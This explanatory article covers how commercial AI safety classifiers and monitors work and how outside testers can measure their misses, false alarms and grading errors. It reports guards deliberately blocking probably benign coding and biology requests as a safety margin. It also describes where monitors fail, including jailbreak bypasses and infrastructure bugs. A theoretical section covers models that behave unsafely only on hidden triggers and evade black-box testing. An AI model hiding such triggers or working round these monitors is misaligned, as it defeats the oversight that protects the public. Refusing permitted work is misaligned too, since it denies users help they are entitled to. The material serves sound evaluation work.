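# Testing AI safety classifiers from the outside, and what logs and internal access add

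## How safety classifiers are built into an AI system

A safety classifier is an automated system that reads a language model's input, output or internal state and estimates whether the content is something the operator does not want to serve. AI companies run these classifiers mostly for subjects where a detailed answer could contribute to mass harm, such as biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Companies also train the models to refuse such requests, but that training does not hold up well enough against people who try to defeat it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for adding separate monitoring to Google's Gemini models.

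A classifier only produces a verdict, and other software has to act on it. A guard is a classifier together with the rule that acts on its verdict. An input guard reads the request before the model answers. An output guard reads the answer, either as the model writes it or before the system delivers it. A layer is any part of the system that can stop harmful content, including the model's own refusal and the later review of accounts. A stop is any outcome in which the user does not get the requested answer, whichever layer caused it.

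### One request from start to finish

The input guard on a commercial model usually reads much more than the user's question. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in 2026 with unusually broad guards. Their classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads: files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected applications. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A tester who leaves web search on may measure the guard's reaction to a search result.

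When a classifier flags a request, the simplest response is to refuse before the model writes anything. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if a user may be violating its policies, the company may instead delay streaming (showing the answer piece by piece as the model writes it) while it runs further checks. If a check fails, the user sees no text.

When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic often hands it to a weaker model. In Anthropic's apps, a Fable request that trips the biology classifier currently falls back to Claude Opus 5, and one that trips the cybersecurity classifier falls back to Opus 4.8, with a notice on the screen. Users can turn fallback off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Developers who reach the model through the API, its programming interface, have to turn fallback on. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies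 the fallback to Opus 5 on the grounds that it cannot give a malicious user as much help. The weaker model has its own safeguards, which may also block the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some higher-risk requests on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 go to a less capable model, while others are blocked outright. Fallback complicates testing because the answer comes from a model other than the one under test.

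A guard can also run without any visible effect. In a shadow deployment, the operator runs a classifier on live traffic and records its classifications without acting on them, usually to test a new guard before anyone depends on it.

If the input guard lets the request through, the model itself answers or refuses. Refusal rates differ a lot between models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ran on the model without its production classifiers, and OpenAI notes that they measure only one layer. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk. Two testers who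 send identical words from different accounts may therefore get different results, even if neither has made a mistake.

The output guard comes next. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that, starting with the Claude 4 models, classifiers can stop an answer while it is streaming. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text, but the user may already have read it. A guard that waits for the complete answer avoids this problem, but then every user has to wait longer before seeing any text.

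Some models act as agents, running programs and using websites over many steps. For this kind of work, OpenAI has added a monitor to Astra that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If the monitor flags an action, a user in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may have to review it before the task continues. In the API, the task stops. The monitor targets misconduct by the model rather than the user, but for someone testing from outside, it is another possible reason for a request to fail.

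A classifier can check an answer after the user has received it. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, that OpenAI sometimes runs asynchronously so that the user gets a quick answer and OpenAI can still intervene if the classifier later finds unsafe content. A tester who receives an answer therefore cannot conclude that every classifier passed it.

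The last layer works on accounts and on patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists retroactive analysis of misuse patterns among the model's defences. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends requests rated high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Where a developer attaches a stable identifier to each end user, OpenAI can block that one user instead, and every later GPT-5 request under the identifier fails. Somebody who sends several hundred harmful test prompts from one account may therefore be blocked partway through the test, after which the harmless control questions will fail too.

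### Policy, score and threshold

The policy is the written statement of what the guard should and should not flag. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* paraphrases one rule, which allows help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anthropic generates synthetic examples from the constitution and trains the classifier on them, so the classifier does not need the constitution as an input when it runs. Other classifiers, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take the written policy as an input alongside the content. This makes the policy easy to change, though OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained specifically for the task may do better on more complex risks.

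Most classifiers turn content into a score. The network computes a number z, called a logit, which ranges from strongly negative (harmless) to strongly positive (harmful). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then converts z to a score between 0 and 1, and the guard flags the content if σ(z) is greater than a threshold τ. Some guards have no threshold. For example, the prompted language models that Kramár and colleagues tested receive the content with a fixed instruction to classify it and return a yes or no directly.

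A guard's recall is the share of the harmful items it receives that it flags. A false alarm is a flag on content that the guard's policy allows. Lowering the threshold raises recall but produces more false alarms. In practice, companies seem to start by limiting false alarms. For the experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's current guard design, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) mostly set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of both errors, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on ordinary content.

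Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this a safety margin. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to exempt benign uses, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. At the end of June, by contrast, Anthropic had made its cybersecurity guard broader, training a new classifier to block a reported bypass and accepting that it would flag more routine coding and debugging.

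For these reasons, it is hard to tell why a harmless question was blocked. The classifier may have made an error, the threshold may be low, or the policy may cover the question. Anthropic describes blocks inside the safety margin as false positives, even though the classifier is doing what Anthropic set it to do. An outsider who has not read the policy cannot strictly count false alarms, only blocks that look unreasonable. That count will also be out of date once the company retrains the classifier.

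### The main designs

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guards against jailbreaks. It sorts the guards by whether they act before, during or after the model processes a request, and by whether they judge single tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), whole messages or whole conversations. For a tester, the most useful distinction is probably what each classifier receives, since it cannot react to anything else.

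A separate text classifier is a second model, usually a smaller one, that reads only text. Developers can place it in front of almost any model. But Kramár and colleagues point out that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost.

A streaming output classifier is a text classifier that reads the answer while the model is still writing it. It scores the unfinished text repeatedly, and one flag blocks everything that follows, so a long harmless answer creates many chances for a false alarm. If the classifier reads only the answer, it also lacks the request, which some answers need to make sense.

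An exchange classifier supplies the missing context by reading the answer together with the conversation so far. It reads the prompt alone first, then the answer in batches as the model produces it. Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input classifier worked as an exchange classifier without special training. Their exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of separate input and output classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now read the outputs.

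A linear probe takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes at every layer as it processes each token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, then adds up the results and a constant to get a logit, z = W·ψ + b, where ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights and b for the constant. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier.

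The probe's per-token scores must be combined into one verdict. Averaging them over a long document dilutes the scores from a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues found that probes they had trained on short texts generalised poorly to long ones, and got better results from designs that use the highest score, or the highest average over a short window, instead of the overall mean. They studied only probes on inputs. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

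A cascade puts a classifier that is cheap to run in front of a more expensive one. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the system compares a probe's score with two thresholds. It passes the request if the score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision. One such cascade beat Flash alone on the test data at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost. In an OpenAI system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a fast classifier first checks only whether the content concerns a high-harm topic such as biology, and a more expensive classifier then looks for harm. A harmless biology question will therefore reach the second stage of that system, but it may well not in a cascade whose first stage looks for harm.

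### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers++ to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has published its design in some detail. Anthropic started with an input classifier and a streaming output classifier, then replaced the pair with one exchange classifier. It next added a smaller text classifier as a first stage, and finally swapped that smaller classifier for a probe. If the original pair's computation is set at 100, the single exchange classifier used 150, the two-stage system 27.8, and the version with the probe 3.5. Part of the saving came from newer base models and a more efficient software pipeline rather than from the architecture. These cut the second-stage classifier's computation to about a third.

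In the final system, the probe receives Sonnet 4.5's activations for every exchange while the model is writing. In the experiments behind the design, which used Claude Sonnet 4, the probe used activations from all layers, and versions with fewer layers performed worse. During training, the team averaged the logits over a window of 16 tokens so that one odd token could not flag a whole exchange. In operation, a running average serves the same purpose and requires storing only one number.

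Training a classifier to judge unfinished answers is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can share the same opening before one of them turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the score towards 0.5 throughout that harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed logit. Positions with low scores then have almost no weight, and a confidently high score in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty.

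When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a text classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned for the purpose. The final score combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

This guard can stop an answer even when its two parts disagree. In an invented example, the system flags anything with a final logit above zero, and the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2. If the text classifier gives −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25 and the answer continues. If the text classifier gives −2, the result is 1.10 − 0.90 = 0.20 and the system stops the answer, although the text classifier alone would have called the exchange harmless.

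The probe's score remains useful after the better text classifier has been called in, because each catches some of the other's errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier correlated less closely than those of two text classifiers. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. That may be right, but the correlation does not establish it, and Kramár and colleagues report that their own probe techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

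The probe can raise many false alarms because a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not deny the user an answer. In a month of shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in every 110 escalated exchanges. The different roles of the two stages are clearer in the earlier cascade of two text classifiers. The team set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal testing, and set the second by the refusal rate on WildChat.

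However, the text classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe lets through, because it never receives them. The cascade's recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the probe escalates, multiplied by the share of those that the final score flags. If the two shares were 95% and 90%, the cascade would catch 85.5% of harmful exchanges, and a perfect second stage would raise that only to 95%.

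Receipt means that the harmful content reached the guard complete and in a form the guard could judge. A miss means that the guard received the content but scored it below its threshold. If the probe fails to escalate a harmful exchange, the probe has missed it, but the text classifier never received it, so retraining the text classifier would not help. Harmful content can also get out when no classifier is at fault. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and testing that infrastructure bugs could work as effective jailbreaks, no matter how good the classifier was.

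### What a tester can see

How much of this a tester can observe depends on access. With black-box access the tester can send requests and see responses, and nothing else. Log access adds a record of which guards ran on each request, what they scored and what the system then did. With white-box access the tester can run the guard separately and inspect its policy, scores, weights or internal activations. (Wang and colleagues use "black-box" and "white-box" for something else, namely whether a guard needs to see inside the model it protects. A linear probe is white-box in their sense even if the tester sees nothing.)

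A tester with black-box access who sends a harmful test item and gets no answer may not know what stopped it. The input guard may have blocked the item, or the model may have refused. An output guard may have cut the answer off before the first visible word, or a delayed stream may have failed its extra check. Earlier tests may also have put the account on a stricter setting. Labels in the response help only in part. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the June 2026 version of Anthropic's API gave classifier blocks and the model's own refusals the same stop reason, "refusal", and used a separate field to name the classifier.

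The tester needs to know which layer stopped a request, because a stop at one layer leaves the later layers untested. If the input guard blocks the request, the output guard has no response to check. If the input guard blocked all of a hundred attempts, the result would be the same even if the output guard were switched off.

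## Measuring misses and false alarms

Whether a guard has made an error depends on the policy it is judged against. If the policy prohibits everything to do with virology, blocking a virology student is correct. A tester therefore has to choose a policy before counting errors, which is difficult when the developer has not published its own.

### Whose errors to count

Claude Fable 5 shows how much this choice matters. In cybersecurity, Anthropic wants its classifiers to block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender as easily as from an attacker. The classifiers also block some probably benign requests as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and expected the extra blocks to frustrate people.

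Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 for help with a harmless bug, and the request falls inside the margin. Anthropic intended the block, but to the programmer it is a false alarm. A tester can record both facts by giving each test item two labels, one for whether it is harmful and one for whether the developer's policy covers it.

| Test item | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
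| Harmful | Correct | Miss |
| Probably benign, inside the safety margin | Correct under the developer's policy, false alarm to the user | Miss under the developer's policy, probably harmless |
| Benign, outside the safety margin | False alarm | Correct |

The margin also affects the count of misses. Anthropic rates a jailbreak as minor if it gets only content from the margin past the classifiers. At the end of June 2026, it rated every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor. That may be fair, but an outsider can't check it without knowing where the margin ends.

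The biology update of August 2026 raises a similar problem. Anthropic measured a cut of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks across its products, but that figure counts how often the classifier acted and can't show whether it now misses more harmful requests. Suppose there were 10,000 such fallbacks before the update and 1,500 after it, and that 20 of the original 10,000 came from people who wanted a weapon. The reduction is 85% whether the remaining 1,500 include all 20 of those fallbacks or none of them. Since the launch version blocked almost all biology, most of the lost fallbacks were probably harmless questions. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no miss rate for either version.

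Anthropic also changed the policy and the classifier together. The new policy may allow a question about lab results that the old policy covered, so false-alarm rates measured against each version's own policy are not comparable. Comparing the versions requires one fixed set of items whose harm labels stay the same when the policy changes.

### Building the test set

A useful test set has clearly harmful items, clearly benign items and borderline items, and the tester reports results for each group separately. Misses on clearly harmful items and false alarms on clearly benign ones are hard to dispute. Borderline items show roughly where the guard starts flagging content, but people will dispute their labels, so including them in a single accuracy figure makes that figure disputable too.

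A set of harmful requests made up mostly of ones that any well-trained model refuses will overstate what a guard adds. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, gave seven classifiers 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three wordings. Each classifier flagged a larger share of the requests that the target model refused than of those it answered. For the four text guards, the share was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large.

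At least two people who know the subject should label the items independently, with the written policy in front of them. Raw agreement between them is misleading because two people who guess will also agree fairly often. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which the labellers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two experts agree on 90% of the items and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Items on which the experts still disagree after discussion belong in the borderline group.

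### Public prompts and novel prompts

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the guard's training data. The guard may then recognise those items without having learned anything general about harm. Public benchmarks are the obvious risk because anyone who trains a guard can download them.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, more than any other guard, but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

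However, the two sets also differ in their share of benign prompts. Roughly 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were benign, compared with 10 of the 145 novel ones. Accuracy counts a benign prompt that the guard lets through as a success, so a guard that rarely flags anything will score better on the public set even if it recognises harmful prompts equally well in both. The accuracy of Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% on the public set to 24.8% on the novel one. A rough calculation from Young's published totals puts its recall on harmful prompts at 21% to 22% on the public set and between 19% and 27% on the novel one, so the mix of prompts could account for the whole fall. The mix explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's fall, because its recall dropped from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

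That leaves the cause of Qwen3Guard's drop unclear. Young concedes that the data cannot prove contamination, and that the novel prompts may over-represent kinds of attack that looked likely to succeed. The novel prompts may simply be harder. A cleaner test would use new prompts in the same style as the old ones, because a drop there would be much more direct evidence of memorisation.

Some of the labels also look doubtful. Young's example of a novel attack includes a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many policies would presumably allow that question. The labellers agreed closely (κ = 0.89), but this does not show that their labels match each guard's policy. Young judged guards from several organisations against one set of expected answers, so some of the "errors" may be differences in policy.

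Novel test items also lose their novelty once a developer trains on them. After Amazon researchers reported the bypass that led to the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier against it and now reports a block rate above 99% for that specific technique. That figure is little evidence of recall on other techniques. A tester who wants to reuse a test set should keep part of it unpublished and never send that part to a company's service, since any item sent might end up in training data.

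### Recall, false alarms, precision and base rates

Every test of a guard sorts items into four cells. In an invented month of traffic, 10 out of a million exchanges are harmful. The guard has 90% recall and flags 0.05% of all exchanges, the rate Anthropic reported for its two-stage guard in shadow deployment.

| | Guard flags | Guard lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
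| Allowed by the policy | 491 | 999,499 | 999,990 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%, so the miss rate is 10%. The false-alarm rate is the flagged share of the second row, 491 out of 999,990, or about 0.049%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, comes from the first column and is 9 out of 500, or 1.8%.

A guard with high recall and a tiny false-alarm rate can still be wrong more than 98% of the time when it flags an item, because the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful, is so low. If the tester ran the same guard on 300 harmful and 300 benign items, it would flag about 270 of the harmful items and most likely none of the benign ones, so its precision would be close to 100%. A tester can therefore learn almost nothing about precision in use from precision on a balanced test set. Recall and the false-alarm rate on the test set are more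 reliable guides to performance in use, provided that the harmful and benign test items resemble the harmful and benign items in real traffic.

Accuracy, the share of all items the guard gets right, is an even worse measure. In the example it is 99.95%, but a guard that never flagged anything would reach 99.999%. In Young's comparison, a community-made version of Llama Guard handled 99.4% of benign prompts correctly but caught only 4.5% of harmful ones.

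Some outputs do not fit into any of the four cells. Young found that Nemotron-Safety-8B, from the chip company Nvidia, wrote a substantive reply instead of a verdict in 13.6% of its responses. The software around the guard might treat a missing verdict as a flag or as a pass, so the tester should report these cases separately and say which rule the test assumed.

### What AUC leaves out

Recall and the false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. A guard that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful item above every benign one gets 1. Computing AUC requires the guard's scores, so a tester who sees only whether a request went through can't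 use it.

A high AUC does not guarantee useful recall. In an extreme hypothetical case, every harmful item scores above 96% of benign items and below the other 4%, so the AUC is 0.96. If the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of benign traffic, the guard catches no harmful items, because they all score below the threshold.

Real guards show a milder version of this. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. On the hardest of the three wordings, WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, had an AUC of 0.96 but flagged only 54% of the harmful requests. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.85 and flagged 40% of them, and only 26% of those that the target model answered. Anthropic mostly tuned its research classifiers to a stricter target, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, so recall at a stated false-alarm rate seems a much better summary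 than AUC for guards of this kind.

### How many items a claim needs

If a tester sends 300 harmful items and the guard flags all of them, the upper 95% bound on the miss rate is about 1%. This is because, if the true miss rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. For n items without a miss, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support a claim that the guard misses fewer than one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 independent harmful items and no misses.

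The hardest condition to meet is that the test items be independent. If the 300 items are 30 rewordings each of 10 basic requests, and the guard treats all rewordings of a request alike, the test contains only 10 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to about 26%. Most real sets fall between this case and full independence. Karne resampled whole requests when computing intervals, so that three wordings of one request did not count as three separate requests. Sending the same item several times shows whether the outcome varies between attempts, but it does not add independent observations.

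Measuring false alarms takes larger samples than measuring misses because false-alarm rates are lower. A guard that flags 0.05% of benign traffic flags one item in 2,000 on average. If a tester sends 1,000 benign items and sees no flags, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, six times the true rate. Benign items are easy to get, but even with Karne's 10,000 prompts, a false-alarm rate of 1% is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points either way.

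Comparing two guards, or one guard before and after retraining, is easier if both receive the same items. In an invented test with 300 harmful items, the old version misses 20 and the new one misses 10. If these results came from two separate sets, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time between equally good guards. On a shared set, the tester can ignore the items that both versions catch or both miss. Suppose 8 items get past both, 12 get past only the old version and 2 get past only the new one. A split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The standard form of this calculation is McNemar's test, which Young applied to pairs of guards.

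### Errors in grading

With black-box access, the tester has to decide from each response whether the system delivered the requested content. A person can do this for a few hundred responses. For larger tests, researchers rely on a refusal judge, which may be a list of stock refusal phrases or a language model that classifies the response. The judge's errors then affect the guard's measured error rates.

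Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested three judges for detecting refusals on 200 responses from 32 models. Two people labelled the responses and settled disagreements by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 compliant answers. A list of 31 phrases found only 53 of the 94 refusals (56.4%), mostly because the others were worded indirectly. GPT-4o, given only an instruction, found 89.4%. A small model fine-tuned for the task found 92.6%, but also labelled 12.3% of the compliant answers as refusals.

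Errors of this size can distort a result badly. Let r be the share of true refusals that the judge finds and f the share of compliant answers that it wrongly calls refusals. For the phrase list, r is 0.564 and f is 0.038. If a system really refuses half of all requests, the phrase list will report 0.5 × 0.564 + 0.5 × 0.038, or about 30%. A tester who knows r and f can undo this:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

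Here that gives (0.301 − 0.038) / 0.526, which is 50% again.

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new responses as on the checked ones, and there is reason to doubt that. The fine-tuned judge misclassified 12.3% of compliant answers as refusals on average. Yet when Quan and colleagues used it on the full benchmark, ten of the 32 models had a refusal rate of 0.0% over 631 prompts. If the judge had the same error rate for every model, each of those ten would have shown dozens of false refusals. The accuracy of phrase matching also varies between samples. It agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), but on only 77.5% in Quan and colleagues' sample. The validation sample should therefore come from the system under test.

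The direction of the error matters as much as its size. A phrase list that misses refusals makes the safeguards look worse than they are. Several model-based judges make the opposite error and label answers as refusals, which is more dangerous in a safety test because the tester then records the safeguards as having worked when they failed. Human reviewers for *The Alignment Veto* (2025) read 500 responses that a small language model had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them. The panel of judges in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) did better, matching the human majority on 45 of 50 responses, but all five errors were answers labelled as refusals. With only 50 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the panel's agreement rate is 78.6% to 95.7%.

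Many of these disputes concern partial compliance, where a response declines at one point and helps at another. The human annotators split two to one on all five of the panel's errors. A separate "partial" label seems better than forcing such responses into one of two classes. Testers can also focus human review on the kinds of cases where a judge is weak. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a phrase filter was right in all 54 cases where the phrase opened the response. All four of its errors came from phrases in the middle of a substantive answer, so reviewing only the mid-response matches would have caught them.

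Judging harm is harder than judging refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) compared a language-model judge with two human reviewers on 200 cases. Agreement on whether the response helped, deflected or refused was almost perfect, with κ of 0.89 and 0.93. Agreement on whether the case involved harm was much lower, with κ of 0.56 and 0.50, because the judge labelled too many cases as harmful. In specialised fields, judges can instead miss harm. Quan and colleagues asked language models to judge protein sequences that specialised software had already screened as plausible and probably toxic, and the best judge recognised 17.5% of them. The software's result is only a prediction, but a general-purpose judge plainly could not replace it.

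The classifier under test is the worst choice of judge. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) used one harmfulness classifier both to filter a small open model's output and to measure how often attacks succeeded. As Abdulkadir acknowledges, any content that the classifier wrongly labels harmless passes the filter and then counts as harmless in the results. If a classifier misses 40% of harmful answers and is also the judge, the measured miss rate can be zero.

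Self-grading can also make a guard look worse. In one of Abdulkadir's settings, the filter substituted a stock refusal for every answer with a harm score of 0.5 or more. The classifier still counted 90% of the jailbreak attempts as successes, down from 98% with no filter. The most likely explanation is that the classifier scores the prompt and answer together, and rated many of the stock refusals as harmful because of the prompt. If so, the test counted many blocked attempts as successful jailbreaks. A second judge with different training data would help, as would human review of a random sample that includes responses the guard let through.

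### Srivastava's limit

All of these calculations concern items like those in the test set. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) examines what happens when failures are rare in the test but common in use. The paper considers a model that behaves unsafely on certain inputs, called triggers, and is indistinguishable from a safe model on all others. Triggers make up a share ε of the inputs the tester draws from and a larger share δ of the inputs in deployment.

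If a fraction ε of test items contain the trigger, a tester who draws m independent items hits at least one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m. When one item in 100,000 contains the trigger, 300 draws have a 0.3% chance of including it. Hitting the first one takes 1/ε draws on average, or 100,000, and a 95% chance of hitting one takes about 3/ε, or 300,000, which is the 3/n rule solved for n.

The greater difficulty is that a clean result does not bound the failure rate in deployment. Suppose that the unsafe model causes harm on every trigger and never otherwise, and that triggers make up 10% of real traffic. The safe model then has a failure rate of 0% and the unsafe one 10%, but in 997 out of 1,000 tests with 300 items the tester sees the same responses from both. Any single estimate must be far off for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that the worst-case average error is at least

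(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

where L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, here 1. In the example this comes to about 2.5 percentage points, and no cleverer way of analysing the 300 responses can reduce it.

This result assumes that the draws are independent and come from a fixed distribution, which may not hold for a given guard. A different theorem covers a tester who chooses each item based on earlier results. In it, Srivastava places the triggers at random so that no strategy can find them faster than chance. But random placement also makes the triggers as rare in deployment as in testing, on average, so the guaranteed error shrinks to (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.00025 percentage points for the same ε and m. Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic secret, available in deployment but hidden from the tester, to get triggers that are common in deployment and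 that an adaptive tester still cannot find.

The theorems also describe the worst models Srivastava could construct, and Srivastava concedes that ordinary trained models may not behave this way. They concern language models rather than guards, though the arithmetic of rare triggers applies to any system. For a guard, the most doubtful assumption is probably that nothing looks unusual away from the trigger. A classifier that misses one item may well give similar items lower scores than it should. A tester who could read the scores would notice this, but one who sees only whether each request went through gets no warning until a score falls below the threshold.

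## Telling which layer stopped a request

Along with the text of an answer, a commercial API usually returns other information, which may include an error code, a reason for stopping, a policy category and the name of the model that answered. These signals help a tester narrow down which layer acted, but they rarely identify it conclusively. Companies provide them mostly so that developers can handle blocked requests, which seldom requires knowing which classifier fired.

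### What the Claude API returns

Anthropic documents three kinds of refusal for the Claude API. If a request fails a validation or copyright check, the API returns a 400 error. If a safety classifier intervenes, the API returns code 200, which means success, with the stop reason "refusal". If Claude itself declines, it does so in ordinary text, in the same format as any other answer.

A tester who counts only errors misses every classifier stop, because the API does not return these stops as errors. Suppose a test sends 100 harmful requests, of which 2 fail validation, a classifier stops 60, Claude declines 30 and 8 get an answer. A script that counts errors would find 2 stops instead of 92. A script that searches for refusal phrases would find at most the 30 refusals Claude wrote, because a response that a classifier stopped before any output has no text to search. In a batch, where a tester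 submits many requests together, the API labels even a classifier stop "succeeded".

Anthropic's pages are not fully consistent about what "refusal" means. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that the model's own refusals also had the stop reason "refusal" in June 2026. Anthropic's guide to its agent software describes checking for "refusal" as the simplest way to detect that the model has declined. The signal has also changed, since Anthropic originally sent no category or explanation with a classifier stop. A tester who keeps every raw response and its date can at least reclassify the results later.

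### What each signal supports

| Signal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error code | The request failed a check outside the model, or the account hit a limit | Whether any classifier ran |
| Stop reason "refusal" | A classifier probably intervened | Which classifier, and whether the request or the answer set it off |
| Policy category | The classifier placed the content in that policy area | Which part of the system fired |
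| Partial answer | The stop came after the model began to write | Whether the request contributed to the verdict |
| Switch to another model | A classifier flagged this turn or an earlier one | What the original model would have answered |
| Refusal in the model's own words | The request probably got past the input guard | Whether an output guard would catch a harmful answer |
| Slow response | Something took extra time | Whether it was a check, a second model or ordinary load |

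When a request is stopped before any text appears, an input guard may have blocked it, or an output guard may have held the answer back. A later stop can look the same if the tester has turned on fallback but not streaming. If a classifier then stops Fable 5 halfway through an answer, the API leaves out the partial text and returns only the fallback model's answer. Anthropic lists the abandoned attempt's output tokens in the usage record, so it helps to check the token counts as well as the text. A count above zero means the model had started to write. A count of zero suggests an input guard, but less firmly, because it is unclear whether the API would count text that a guard held back.

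If the model returns part of an answer before the stop, an input guard that decides before the model runs did not stop the request. The answer alone may still not have triggered the classifier. An exchange classifier judges the input and output together, so it may make no sense to ask which one caused the stop.

The category field in the Claude API is either empty or has one of five values: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning) and "general_harms". Each category is a policy area that several classifiers may cover. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable has the chemical and biological weapons classifiers that Anthropic runs on all its recent frontier models, plus a new and much broader biology classifier. Either could plausibly account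 for a stop labelled "bio", so a tester can't count every such stop as evidence that the weapons classifier works. The explanation that comes with the category is little help because Anthropic warns that its wording is not stable.

Test software can also cause stops. If a tester asks the model to put its reasoning in a fixed field to make grading easier, that instruction alone can trigger "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic also warns that once a classifier has stopped a turn, later requests in the same conversation will keep failing until the developer removes or rephrases that turn. If a tester sends twenty items in one conversation and the third triggers a stop, the seventeen results after it are probably worthless, so each item needs a fresh conversation.

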